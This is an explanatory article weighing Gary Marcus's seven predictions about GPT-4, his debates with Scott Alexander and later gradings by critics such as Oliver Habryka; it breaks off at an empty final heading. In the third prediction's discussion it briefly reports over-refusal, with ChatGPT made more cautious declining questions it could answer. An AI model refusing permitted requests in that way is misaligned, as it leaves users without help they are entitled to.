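# Gary Marcus's predictions about GPT-4 and how they were graded

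## What Marcus predicted in December 2022

In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, a blog post of 25 December 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made seven predictions about GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released about eleven weeks later. He expected it to impress people but still make things up, reason unreliably and be hard to control. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus (2025) judged that the predictions had largely held. Critics have called them too vague to be disproved, shared by everyone, or wrong.

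Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University and founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. Since his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he has argued that neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, cannot explain the mind without explicit symbols and rules.

### Language models at the end of 2022

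A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Users give it the start of a passage, called a prompt, and it produces a likely continuation. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its predecessor GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

GPT-3 was developed by scaling up GPT-2. Scaling means improving a model by making it larger and training it on more data with more computing power, without changing its basic design. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, called their method a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the one behind GPT-2. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which GPT-2 mostly could not, and average accuracy across 42 benchmarks (fixed sets of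 test questions for comparing models) rose with model size. Brown and colleagues also found that GPT-3 still struggled on some tests, including some about whether one sentence follows from another.

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or made up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model presents the error as fact, which makes it hard for a user to spot.

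OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people signed up in less than two weeks. But a commentary from Marcus's blog, reprinted in *Communications of the ACM*, described the chatbot as not particularly more powerful than earlier versions of GPT-3. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) admitted that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, that slightly rewording a question could turn a failure into a correct answer, and that it sometimes went along with harmful requests. In one of Marcus's own examples, ChatGPT recommended churros for surgery, saying that their compact size allowed greater precision. The programming site Stack Overflow had temporarily banned computer-generated submissions.

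### The argument with Scott Alexander

Marcus had much the same argument in June 2022 with Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. In *My Bet*, Alexander described what he saw as a familiar cycle. Someone releases an impressive model. Somebody else, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks require true intelligence. A bigger model then does the tasks, and the critic looks for slightly harder ones. Alexander called the failures flubs, meaning simple questions that a model gets wrong but a person would get right.

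Alexander had tested this with prompts Marcus published in January 2020 that had defeated GPT-2. When one prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. Alexander gave nine of the prompts to an advanced version of GPT-3, along with similar questions in case OpenAI had patched Marcus's own examples by hand. The newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marked. He also tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed when Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested it, and scored the newer version at 4.5. Alexander argued that these mistakes could not show what GPT models lacked, because each new model corrected so many of them, but he did not conclude that Marcus was wrong about intelligence.

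In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that newer models were more likely to answer any given question correctly, but denied that anything fundamental had changed. He argued that they had seen more data about how people use sequences of words but still had no "cognitive models of the world", so anyone who wanted to could still break them. He also passed on Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only the questions the old version got wrong, and so could not have noticed any that the new version had begun to get wrong. When Davis ran the full set, he found a more modest improvement, with some answers getting worse. The objection is a fair one about the size of the improvement, but Marcus had already accepted that there was one.

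Marcus then offered a bet. He wrote that if GPT-4 kept basically the same architecture (network design) with more data, and OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to it, they would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. He said there might be fewer glaring errors per attempt, and that breaking the model might take three paragraphs of prompt instead of one.

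Alexander declined the bet in his reply, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, because he also expected them to find many problems. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus called his own offer a "sucker bet".

The two disagreed about the more distant future. Alexander imagined a test containing every reasoning problem a person could be given. If GPT-2 scored 20% on it and GPT-3 scored 40%, he asked, why should some later GPT not score 100%? The figures were invented, and the dispute was over whether scores would keep rising, but he was right that failures by two models of increasing ability do not show where the increase will stop. He also doubted that modelling the world is a separate skill that people have and pattern-matchers lack. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% of them right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He suggested that human reasoning also grows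 out of pattern-matching, which gets deeper with more brainpower.

Marcus replied that he had never claimed proof, only evidence that researchers should consider alternatives. He said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just a bigger GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole movies and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives.

Both men also gave probabilities about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Alexander thought it 40% likely that AGI would arrive without any further paradigm shift, and Marcus thought it 10% likely. Alexander gave a 66% chance that AGI could be achieved without neurosymbolic AI, and Marcus gave 20%. Neurosymbolic AI, the approach Marcus favours, joins neural networks to explicit rules, knowledge or symbolic programs. Alexander listed these numbers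 side by side in *Open Thread 228* and ended the exchange there.

In a related bet that was still open, Alexander had wagered $100 with a reader called Vitor that by June 2025 an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five complicated scenes, such as a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o had drawn all five. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but produced new scenes that the same model got wrong. He also raised the possibility of contamination, meaning that the test prompts were in the model's training data, because they had been public for three years.

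### The seven predictions

By December, Marcus knew several people who had tried GPT-4, and all of them were impressed. He guaranteed that "minds will be blown" and expected the new model to eclipse ChatGPT completely. He also expected it to have more parameters and much more training data than GPT-3. He put GPT-3's training data at 750 gigabytes of text, while *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* gives 570. "GPT-4 is going to be a monster," he wrote, and The Decoder picked up the word in its headline, *ChatGPT is just a taste of a "monster" GPT-4 says Gary Marcus*.

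Marcus's pessimism rested on a rumour that GPT-4 was "architecturally essentially the same as GPT-3". If so, he reasoned, it would also be unable to build internal models of how the world works, and therefore unable to understand things at an abstract level. One of the prompts from 2020, in which someone leaves their keys in a pub and goes home, shows what he had in mind. A reader keeps track of where the keys are, but GPT-2's continuation placed them on an old genie in a little tower in England. More data makes a sensible continuation more likely, but in Marcus's view it does not give the model a record of where things are.

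There are other explanations for at least some of these errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations to statistical pressure in training and to tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. It proposes changing how benchmarks score answers, whereas Marcus wanted a new architecture. Persistent hallucinations in GPT-4 would fit both explanations.

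Marcus first predicted that GPT-4 would be hard to control, "a bull in a china shop" that would make a significant number of stupid errors in ways that are hard to fully predict. It would often do what the user wanted, but it would be hard to tell in advance when it would not. He did not name a test for this prediction or say how many errors would be significant.

Second, Marcus predicted that GPT-4's reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would remain unreliable. In the largest concession on the list, he said it would solve many of the individual items from earlier benchmarks, but he expected it to still make mistakes, particularly in longer and more complex scenarios. Asked a medical question, it would either resist answering, if its guardrails (the training and filters meant to stop harmful answers) were aggressive, or "occasionally" produce plausible and dangerous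 nonsense. It would not be trustworthy or complete enough to give reliable medical advice. Anyone can test this by asking a model medical questions, but the two outcomes cover so many possible results that only a model that answered freely and almost never dangerously would clearly have proved him wrong.

Marcus's third prediction was that hallucinations would still be "common, and easily induced", increasing the risk that people would use such models to produce misinformation. He did not say how common. He wrote that guardrails "may be in place" but would teeter between too weak, so that users could get round them with specially worded prompts known as jailbreaks, and too strong, so that the model refused reasonable requests. OpenAI had already seen a version of this trade-off when training ChatGPT to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Marcus also predicted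 that bad actors would "eventually" replicate much of GPT-4 without its guardrails, but gave no date.

Marcus's fourth prediction was that developers would not be able to "simply and directly" connect GPT-4's output to a database or a virtual assistant with predictable results, and that people building assistants would be unable to map what users say onto what they intend "reliably enough". An assistant that books restaurant tables, for example, must always give the booking program the day, the time and the number of guests in a form it can read. Developers could test the prediction by trying to build such products, but its qualifiers make the results hard to grade. A connection that works after a good deal of extra engineering might count for or against Marcus.

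In the fifth prediction he came down to cases. GPT-4 by itself would not be an AGI, and without external aids it would be unable to do three particular things:

- beat Cicero, a program from Meta, at the board game Diplomacy
- drive a car reliably
- guide a robot such as Tesla's Optimus well enough to make it anything like as versatile as Rosie, the robot maid in the cartoon *The Jetsons*

Cicero plays Diplomacy, a game in which players negotiate in private, form alliances and sometimes deceive each other before they all move at once. Meta had announced a month earlier that Cicero ranked in the top 10% of a mixed field of players in an online version with short turns. Marcus and Davis, writing in *Communications of the ACM*, stressed that it was not a product of scaling. Its builders had joined a language model to separate hand-designed modules, including a strategic planner based on game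 theory and a filter that removed hallucinated messages, and parts of the design were neurosymbolic. Marcus was therefore measuring GPT-4 against the kind of system he thought researchers should be building. The three cases are the most concrete tests in the post, although the words "by itself" and "without external aids" leave open what it would mean if GPT-4 succeeded with the help of other software. Marcus did concede that GPT-4 would be a fine tool for brainstorming and first drafts.

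The sixth prediction was about alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match what people want and value. Marcus expected alignment to remain "a critical, unsolved problem". He predicted that GPT-4 would not reliably keep its output within a shared set of human values around helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. He also predicted that some of its advice would be "head-scratchingly bad" and that people would discover examples of concealed bias "within days or months". The claim about bias can be checked, but a handful of examples would make it true.

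Marcus's seventh prediction extended well beyond GPT-4. He wrote that large language models "may be seen in hindsight" as part of the eventual route to AGI, but that scaling would help only to a point. Trustworthy AGI would come from more structured systems, with more built-in knowledge and at least some explicit tools for reasoning and planning. Within a decade, "maybe much less", the field would move from purely scaling language models to integrating them with many other techniques, and historians writing in 2043 would conclude that the field had initially overemphasized language models. GPT-4's performance on release could not settle this prediction. Marcus nevertheless hoped that the field would "move on" if all seven predictions proved correct, which by his own dates might take twenty years to establish.

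The seventh prediction is the only one with dates, apart from the loose time frame for finding bias. Marcus did not attach a probability or an error rate to any of the seven, although six months earlier he had been willing to give odds on a paradigm shift.

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Marcus republished the seven predictions in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*, replacing the old model's name with the new one. He said he had trimmed a few lines. The cuts include the passages on medical advice and on bad actors copying the model. He also changed the fourth prediction to refer to people who build "virtual assistants and agents", rather than just virtual assistants.

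## Marcus's case that the predictions held

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. That month, Marcus called it both "amazing" and "a failure" in *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures*. He judged it against *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, his March 2022 essay on problems of truthfulness and reliability in AI, and did not go through his December list. Most of his complaints still matched things he had predicted.

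On the "amazing" side, GPT-4 could process images and did "astonishingly well" on standardized tests such as the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Companies and other organisations, including the education non-profit Khan Academy, had already built products on it. Marcus had predicted that the model would impress people and solve many existing benchmark items, so the test scores did not count against him. The products fit less well with his prediction that developers could not simply connect GPT-4's output to other software with predictable results, although a launch is weak evidence that a product behaves predictably.

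Marcus considered GPT-4 a failure because it solved none of the core problems of truthfulness and reliability. He wrote that alignment was "still shaky" and that nobody could rely on the model to guide robots or scientific discovery. He thought OpenAI's account of the model's limitations read in some ways like his 2022 essay. GPT-4 was clearly better than GPT-3, he wrote, but as far as he could tell it was "only quantitatively better", meaning that it made fewer mistakes of the same kinds.

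Marcus gave the example of Microsoft's search engine Bing, which fed current search results to GPT-4 so that the model didn't need frequent retraining to keep up with the news. He wrote that hallucination "remains rampant" even so, and showed a case from the week before, when Bing was apparently already using GPT-4. A single case doesn't show how often Bing hallucinated.

His last complaint was about OpenAI's secrecy. The company said that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the same broad type of network as GPT-3, and that it had trained the model to predict text and then adjusted it using human feedback. It withheld the model's size, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. Marcus argued that outsiders therefore could not explain the model's successes or predict its failures. That fits his prediction that GPT-4's errors would be hard to foresee, though some of the difficulty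 came from OpenAI's secrecy rather than the technology. The secrecy also weakens the essay's claim that "massive scaling" had not led to a revolution, because GPT-4 was a poor test of scaling if nobody outside OpenAI knew how far the company had scaled it up.

Marcus gave his first verdict on the predictions themselves in early April, in a bracketed remark in *GPT-5 and irrational exuberance*. He wrote that not one of them had proved incorrect and that "every flaw I predicted would persist persisted". The essay was mainly about GPT-5, which some people expected to be an AGI. Marcus thought it a safe bet that GPT-5 would be somewhat better than GPT-4 but have the same kinds of flaws.

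The rest of the essay gives some idea of his evidence. That week, Bing had accused a lawyer of sexual harassment after misreading an article that reported the opposite. GPT-4 played chess about as well as a chess computer from 1978. Marcus cited work by the computer scientist Maarten Sap to dispute the claim that language models had mastered theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and know. He also cited Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who argued that GPT models could not plan.

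Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had been struck by an example in which GPT-4 seemed to understand instructions for compressing a text. Marcus replied that if the model really understood them "in a repeatable and robust way", he would have to rethink many of his assumptions. But other people had tried similar things, with mixed results.

### Kinds of failure and particular examples

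In his argument with Alexander, Marcus accepted that each new model was more likely to get any given question right, but denied that the underlying problem had gone away. His case relies on the same distinction, because his predictions about GPT-4 are mostly about kinds of failure, such as unreliable reasoning about physical objects. OpenAI could correct the model's answer to a particular question about trophies on a table, and the model might still get the next question about counting objects wrong. Refuting Marcus would require showing that the model reliably answers new questions of the same kind.

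This is a reasonable way to test a claim about reasoning. Teachers do the same when they change the numbers in an exam question. Anyone can also use it to check Marcus's view after each release. If he is right, people should keep finding new failures of the old kinds, even when the new model answers the published examples correctly.

A new example of a failure does not show that the failure is still common. A prediction that a flaw will persist can be read leniently, as true if the flaw still occurs at all, or strictly, as true only if the flaw is frequent or serious enough to block the use that the prediction names. Marcus's examples are enough for the lenient reading. But he described hallucinations as "common" and reasoning as "unreliable", and examples alone cannot settle those stronger claims.

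### The verdict of January 2025

Marcus revisited the list in a New Year post, where he also made 25 predictions for 2025. He wrote that the seven predictions on the list had "largely held true (number seven still pending)" for every model released in 2024.

This verdict is softer than the one from April 2023, but it covers more. In April, Marcus was judging one model a few weeks after its release. This time he applied the list to a year of models from several companies, which he had not claimed to do in 2022. The word "largely" allows for exceptions, but he did not say what they were. The seventh prediction, that the field would move beyond pure scaling, could not have been confirmed by April 2023, but it had not proved incorrect either, so the two verdicts are consistent on that point.

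Marcus also wrote in the post that weaknesses in factuality and reasoning persisted, although he expected AI to solve them "someday". He said language models had not quickly and markedly improved assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, which fits his prediction about connecting the models to other software. He wrote that AI-generated misinformation had spread, but that its effects were smaller than he had feared. He also thought, based on comments from people in the industry, that the gains from pure scaling were starting to run out.

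These remarks are the closest he came to grading the predictions separately. He appears never to have published a score for each of the seven, and he gave no error rate with any of his verdicts. A reader cannot tell, for example, whether he thought the prediction about hallucinations had held more firmly than the one about virtual assistants.

Marcus has tallied his results for other predictions. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he reported that by his own count sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 had proved correct. They included predictions that hallucinations and reasoning flubs would "continue to haunt" generative AI, which closely resemble two of his GPT-4 predictions but are easier to satisfy, since a flaw can haunt a technology without being common.

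In the New Year post, Marcus admitted mistakes in two predictions that were not on the GPT-4 list. He wrote that he had been "flat out wrong" about investors, having doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding. He also said he had overstated the case in predicting that 2024 would be the year of disillusionment with AI.

### The list reissued for GPT-5

Marcus reissued the seven predictions for GPT-5 in late July 2025. On 9 August he described the post as two weeks old, and a blog had copied his list by 7 August, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. At the end of the post, Marcus wrote that he had been "right on the money" about GPT-4, dropping the word "largely" from his earlier claim.

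The reissue was a clever way to make his point. If a list of flaws written for one model also fits the next, the flaws probably come from the approach and not from a particular product. Marcus also committed to his predictions before the release, when he could still have been wrong. But his case is weaker because predictions without error rates are easier to reuse. A model that hallucinated half as often as GPT-4 could still match every line about hallucinations.

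When he reworded his predictions, Marcus cut the passage on medical advice, which was one of the few places where he had named a use that the flaws would rule out. He also broadened the prediction about virtual assistants by adding agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. He did not explain these changes.

Marcus made a bigger cut before the numbered list. In 2022 he had based his pessimism on GPT-4's rumoured architecture, but the reissue has no equivalent argument about GPT-5, so it repeats the predictions without the main reason he had given for them. He also kept the phrase "within a decade" in the seventh prediction, although two and a half years had passed. Taken literally, that moved the deadline from 2032 to 2035.

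In *GPT-5*, published two days after the model's release, Marcus (2025) called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He wrote that it might be a "moderate quantitative improvement" but still failed in the same ways as its predecessors on chess, reasoning and vision, and sometimes on counting and basic maths. He had judged GPT-4 in nearly the same way in 2023. Mathieu Acher, whom Marcus consults on chess, had confirmed that GPT-5 still had trouble following the rules, and other users had posted mistakes within hours of the release.

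Marcus tried the model for about an hour. It got several of his first questions right, and OpenAI had already fixed an early problem with counting the letter r in "blueberries". The model "fell apart" only when he turned to images. He would expect known examples to be corrected while other failures remained easy to find. However, one person's hour of use is a small test.

Marcus wrote that he would have been impressed if a week had passed without people finding "boatloads of ridiculous errors". This is the closest he came to setting a pass mark, and it is a very high one for a popular product. If a model answered 100 million questions in a week and got only one in 10,000 ridiculously wrong, people would still have 10,000 ridiculous answers to post.

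Marcus also attributed the recurring failures to distribution shift, the problem that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and badly on cases that do not. In 1998 he had reported experiments in which the networks of that time could not reliably extend general rules beyond their training examples. He now cited a new Arizona State University study of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The researchers called such reasoning "a brittle mirage" that vanishes outside the range of the training data. If distribution shift is the cause, correcting individual mistakes will not remove the problem, because there will always be cases the training data did not cover.

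By his own account, Marcus had been too optimistic about GPT-5. He said the prediction he got most deeply wrong was that OpenAI would save the name for something remarkable. His guarantee in the reissue that "minds will be blown" and that GPT-5 would "totally eclipse" GPT-4 was arguably a second miss. Two weeks later he reported widespread disappointment and called the model just another incremental advance.

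### Marcus on the models of 2026

On 31 August 2026 Elon Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Two days later, Marcus (2026) replied in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that machines still struggled with a "zillion" things that smart people can usually do, and his first example was not making things up. He also returned to ten challenges he had put to the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. Ordinary people could do some of them, and only exceptional people could do the others. He put the number AI had solved at "approximately zero". Marcus was answering Musk, not regrading his GPT-4 predictions, but his position on hallucinations had clearly not changed.

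A day later, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus was much more positive. He called OpenAI's new model "pretty impressive" and noted reports that it was a genuine advance. He quoted ARC Prize's results on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments. Astra scored 63%, or 99% with different software connecting it to the test. As it played, it kept compact symbolic notes on details such as the current level and the lengths of the moving parts. Marcus found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", because he had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade.

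Whether it vindicates him depends on how Astra works. If OpenAI built in separate symbolic machinery, the result supports his seventh prediction, that progress would come from more structured systems. If a scaled-up language model learned to keep such notes, the result looks more like Alexander's 2022 suggestion that modelling the world can grow out of pattern-matching. Marcus said that too little was known about the system, and that the key question was how robust the ability is.

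He made a similar complaint in October, when OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an unreleased model. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) objected that the company had disclosed nothing about the model's architecture or how often it failed. He wrote that the results might be a real step towards AGI, or they might depend on Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and reveal little about other fields. The objection is fair, but his own verdicts also lack a failure rate.

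In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing". He stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and that Alpöge and Claude had relied on the proof checker Lean and its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. A model can make many mistakes and still help produce a correct proof if a checker catches them, so the result may be consistent with the prediction that mathematical reasoning would remain unreliable, even if the list applies to models after GPT-4. Medicine and business have no equivalent of Lean, and Marcus maintained that current AI was still not trustworthy enough for many uses.

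## The critics' case that the predictions were vague, widely shared or wrong

When Marcus wrote in April 2023 that none of his GPT-4 predictions had proved incorrect, a reader graded the first four in the comments. The reader agreed that GPT-4 still made stupid errors, though far fewer than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. But the reader complained that Marcus had worded this prediction so that it was almost impossible for it to fail. The reader marked the prediction about unreliable reasoning wrong, because GPT-4 could answer physics questions and reason its way through a maze. The reader also marked the prediction about hallucinations wrong, writing that Marcus's word "common" had no clear meaning but that hallucinations had become much rarer. The reader thought the prediction about connecting GPT-4 to other software was probably wrong too, having seen an advert for a product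 that did this, although it remained to be seen how well the product worked.

### Vagueness

The reader's complaint about wording is stronger than the grades. A model can solve a maze and some physics questions and still reason unreliably, and hallucinations can become much rarer and still be common. But Marcus and the reader reached opposite verdicts on hallucinations in the same model without disagreeing about any particular fact. They could do so only because Marcus never said how often a model must hallucinate for hallucinations to be common.

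In 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, tried a method that avoids some of these problems. Marcus had asked him to critique a different list, which also has seven items and is easily confused with the GPT-4 predictions. Marcus had summarised that list, which is mostly about the AI industry in 2024, in a tweet in March of that year. In his New Year post, *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus judged all seven items "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, a model OpenAI had announced in December 2024 but not yet released.

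Habryka wrote out the opposite of each prediction and asked which better described what had happened. For example, Marcus had predicted seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, so the opposite was fewer than seven or more than ten. Habryka counted more than 20, from over ten companies, using estimates of training compute from the research group Epoch AI. He still gave Marcus some credit because he thought the prediction reflected something real.

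| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score | Habryka's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | There were more than 20 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed aggressively on price |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage over rivals) for anyone | 0.8 | Ambiguous, but closer to true |
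| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Clearly true |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Adoption was among the fastest of any technology in US history |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | Nvidia and others made very large profits |

The total is 3.25 out of 7. Habryka thought that someone could reasonably argue for 4, but that 5 would be a stretch.

Marcus called the review uncharitable and said that anyone could nitpick almost any set of predictions this way. He was most annoyed about GPT-5, writing that practically everybody had thought it was imminent and that he had taken a risk by saying it was not. Prediction markets partly support him. In January 2024, one gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would arrive before January 2025, and it did not. Habryka replied that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were a bigger deal than GPT-5.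 Both men had a point, because Marcus's prediction combined two claims and only one clearly came true.

Writing out the opposite of a prediction makes it harder for a forecaster to take credit for a statement that fits almost any outcome, but the result depends on how the grader words the opposite. For corporate adoption, Habryka wrote the opposite as adoption being either close to zero or among the most rapid in US history. Marcus replied that many companies had tried AI, but that proofs of concept do not count as adoption. Some commenters also read "modest lasting" as a claim about how much of the adoption would last, which nobody could judge after one year.

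Habryka's total is little help in grading the GPT-4 list. The two lists overlap mainly on hallucinations, and "no robust solution" is a much easier prediction to satisfy than the GPT-4 list's "common, and easily induced". But his method of comparing a prediction with its opposite still applies. The opposite of Marcus's second GPT-4 prediction is that the model would reason reliably about the physical, psychological and mathematical world. In 2023, most people would have chosen Marcus's description of GPT-4 over that one, but many of his opponents would have chosen it before the release as well.

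### Predictions that both sides shared

Scott Alexander declined Marcus's bet on finding failures in GPT-4 because he expected them too. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he described it as a bet that GPT-4 would be perfect, "as if anything ever is!" If both men expected mistakes, finding them cannot show who understood language models better.

Under the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, two people who give the same probability for an event get the same score. The score is (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Marcus and Alexander had each given a probability of 0.97 that people would find stupid errors in GPT-4. People did find them, so each man would score (0.97 − 1)² = 0.0009, which is excellent. A hypothetical optimist who had given a probability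 of only 0.30 would score 0.49.

The two did disagree about the chance of reaching AGI without neurosymbolic AI, which Alexander put at 66% and Marcus at 20%. Alexander will score about 0.12 and Marcus 0.64 if AGI arrives that way, and about 0.44 and 0.04 respectively if it turns out to need neurosymbolic methods. GPT-4 could not settle which forecast was better.

Alexander made some safe predictions of his own. He was 97% confident that before 2030 someone would release a language model that Marcus would admit was significantly better than those of 2022. Marcus already expected GPT-4 to eclipse ChatGPT, so they did not disagree on this either. Alexander made a riskier prediction, with 66% confidence, that by the same date a model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and might, for example, beat a ten-year-old on such questions.

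Marcus's best reply is that he was arguing with much of the AI community, not only with Alexander. He offered the seven predictions "against the tremendous optimism for GPT-4" that he had heard there. Anyone who expected GPT-4 to be reliable enough for medical advice had something to learn from the list. A commenter on Habryka's review similarly said that Marcus's 2024 prediction of seven to ten models at GPT-4's level may have sounded bold to the people he talked to, but sounded cautious to people who had been estimating how many chips Nvidia would make. How much credit Marcus deserves therefore depends on whom he is compared with. Because he attached no probabilities to his GPT-4 predictions, nobody can calculate how much more accurate he was than the optimists.

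Numbers would have made Marcus's predictions more precise, as another forecast of GPT-4 shows. In February 2023, a month before the release, a LessWrong user published predictions based on scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. The user estimated how well GPT-4 would predict text and converted that into a predicted score of 79.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, and the record at the time was 75.2%.

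GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The author called the forecast fairly accurate because it was only 8.1% below the actual score. A commenter replied that it looked much worse when measured by wrong answers, because the author had expected GPT-4 to miss 20.6% of the questions, about 50% more than the 13.6% it missed. The commenter's measure is more useful for judging reliability, but with either one, readers could see how wrong the forecast was and in which direction. They could also see that the author had underestimated the training computing power by a factor of about four, judging by Epoch AI's later estimate, and had wrongly expected a model that could not process images.

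These predictions were easier to check than Marcus's, but they were about different things. An MMLU score does not show whether a model invents legal cases or gives dangerous medical advice, and the author made no predictions about safety. Marcus was asking about problems that were harder to measure, but he could still have chosen a set of new questions and predicted how many GPT-4 would get wrong.

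Alexander later put the dispute in a testable form, as a prediction market about the chatbots of 2028. It will resolve to yes if Marcus, or someone in his role, can find three extremely obvious questions that a leading chatbot gets wrong at least half the time. An average teenager must certainly be able to answer the questions, and they may not rely on bizarre, hacking-like tricks. In October 2025 the market's probability of yes was 43%, though it uses play money.

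### Old mistakes that GPT-4 no longer made

After GPT-4 came out, a LessWrong user gave it the 15 problems from Alexander's post about flubs. Marcus had used these problems to show the failures of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and GPT-4 answered all 15 correctly. This was a clear success for Alexander, who had expected bigger models to fix such mistakes.

The test was informal. The user first told GPT-4 to complete each prompt in 50 words or less and said that short answers were better. This instruction was mainly to save time, and the user thought GPT-4 would have succeeded without it. The user realised afterwards that Alexander's post did not contain all of Marcus's prompts, so the test could not have revealed any new mistakes. Davis made the same objection to Alexander's own test.

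The main dispute in the comments was whether GPT-4 had been trained on Marcus's examples. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had deliberately added the famous ones to the training data, and suggested changing the wording and context before declaring success. The user had tried that with a couple of the problems, and GPT-4 did just as well. GPT-4 also failed to name Marcus's real examples when asked about them, but this is weak evidence that it wasn't trained on them, since a model can learn from a text without being able to identify it later.

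Another commenter pointed out that training on Marcus's and Alexander's posts might not have helped GPT-4 much, because the posts contain GPT-3's bad answers, not better ones. A program that only copied word patterns might have learned to repeat the mistakes. Contamination is a more convincing explanation if OpenAI staff wrote correct answers by hand, but the commenters had no evidence that they did. GPT-4 had probably improved at this kind of problem, though two reworded examples are too few to show by how much.

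Marcus can reply that in his second prediction he conceded such fixes and expected trouble mainly in longer scenarios. All 15 problems were short, so 15 correct answers are compatible with his prediction, and they do not show that GPT-4 reasoned reliably.

The concession makes the prediction more accurate but also harder to refute. The user who ran the test challenged Marcus to write new prompts that would make GPT-4 look dumb and would mostly do the same to GPT-5. A commenter added that if some kinds of problem stay hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark that the models keep failing. This demand is fair, but the predictions Marcus later reissued for GPT-5 describe kinds of failure and don't include specific prompts that other people could run on each new model.

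Another reader of Marcus's April 2023 essay tried a better test. The reader wrote five versions of each of 20 very simple questions and counted how many sets of five a model got entirely right, since someone who understands a question should be able to answer every version. ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 got 44 of the 100 questions right, including six full sets. Bing, which used GPT-4, got 73 right in its "precise" mode but only five full sets. In its "creative" mode, it got 46 right and no full sets.

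These results fit Marcus's view that a new model can answer more questions without becoming dependable. If Bing's mistakes in precise mode had fallen at random, it would have completed about four sets, so its success on one version of a question did little to predict success on the next. But one person wrote the questions, and Bing was a search product built on GPT-4, not the model by itself. A second reader found that GPT-4 got most of the first reader's examples right when told to explain its reasoning before answering. The first reader then asked GPT-4 the same question about balls in a box twice, telling it to reason step by step, and got two different answers. The second reader suspected that the service they had used was sometimes substituting an older model.

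Marcus had twice listed problems that language models could not solve, and later models had solved most of them. In February 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued that Marcus was now listing tasks that existing models could already do, in a post titled *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. Todd wrote that reasoning models were much better at these tasks because they could double-check their work. He stressed that they were still language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. He agreed with Marcus that scaling would eventually run out, but wrote that it "clearly hasn't yet".

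Todd is right that a critic should test the best models available, and the repeated corrections are good evidence against treating any one mistake as a permanent limit. They are weaker evidence that scaling alone can fix such mistakes. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to check its work involves more than enlarging the network and adding text, so Marcus could count it towards his seventh prediction, that the field would combine language models with other techniques, though it is harder to count as the move towards explicit rules and built-in knowledge that he also predicted.

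Another commenter on the 15-problem test defended critics who keep finding new failures, arguing that there is no agreed list of abilities that would prove a machine has general intelligence, so it is reasonable to keep pointing out important abilities it lacks. This defence works for the claim that GPT-4 was not an AGI, but less well for predictions about particular weaknesses, because a critic who replaces each solved problem with a harder one may be describing a weakness that is shrinking.

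### A dataset of Marcus's claims

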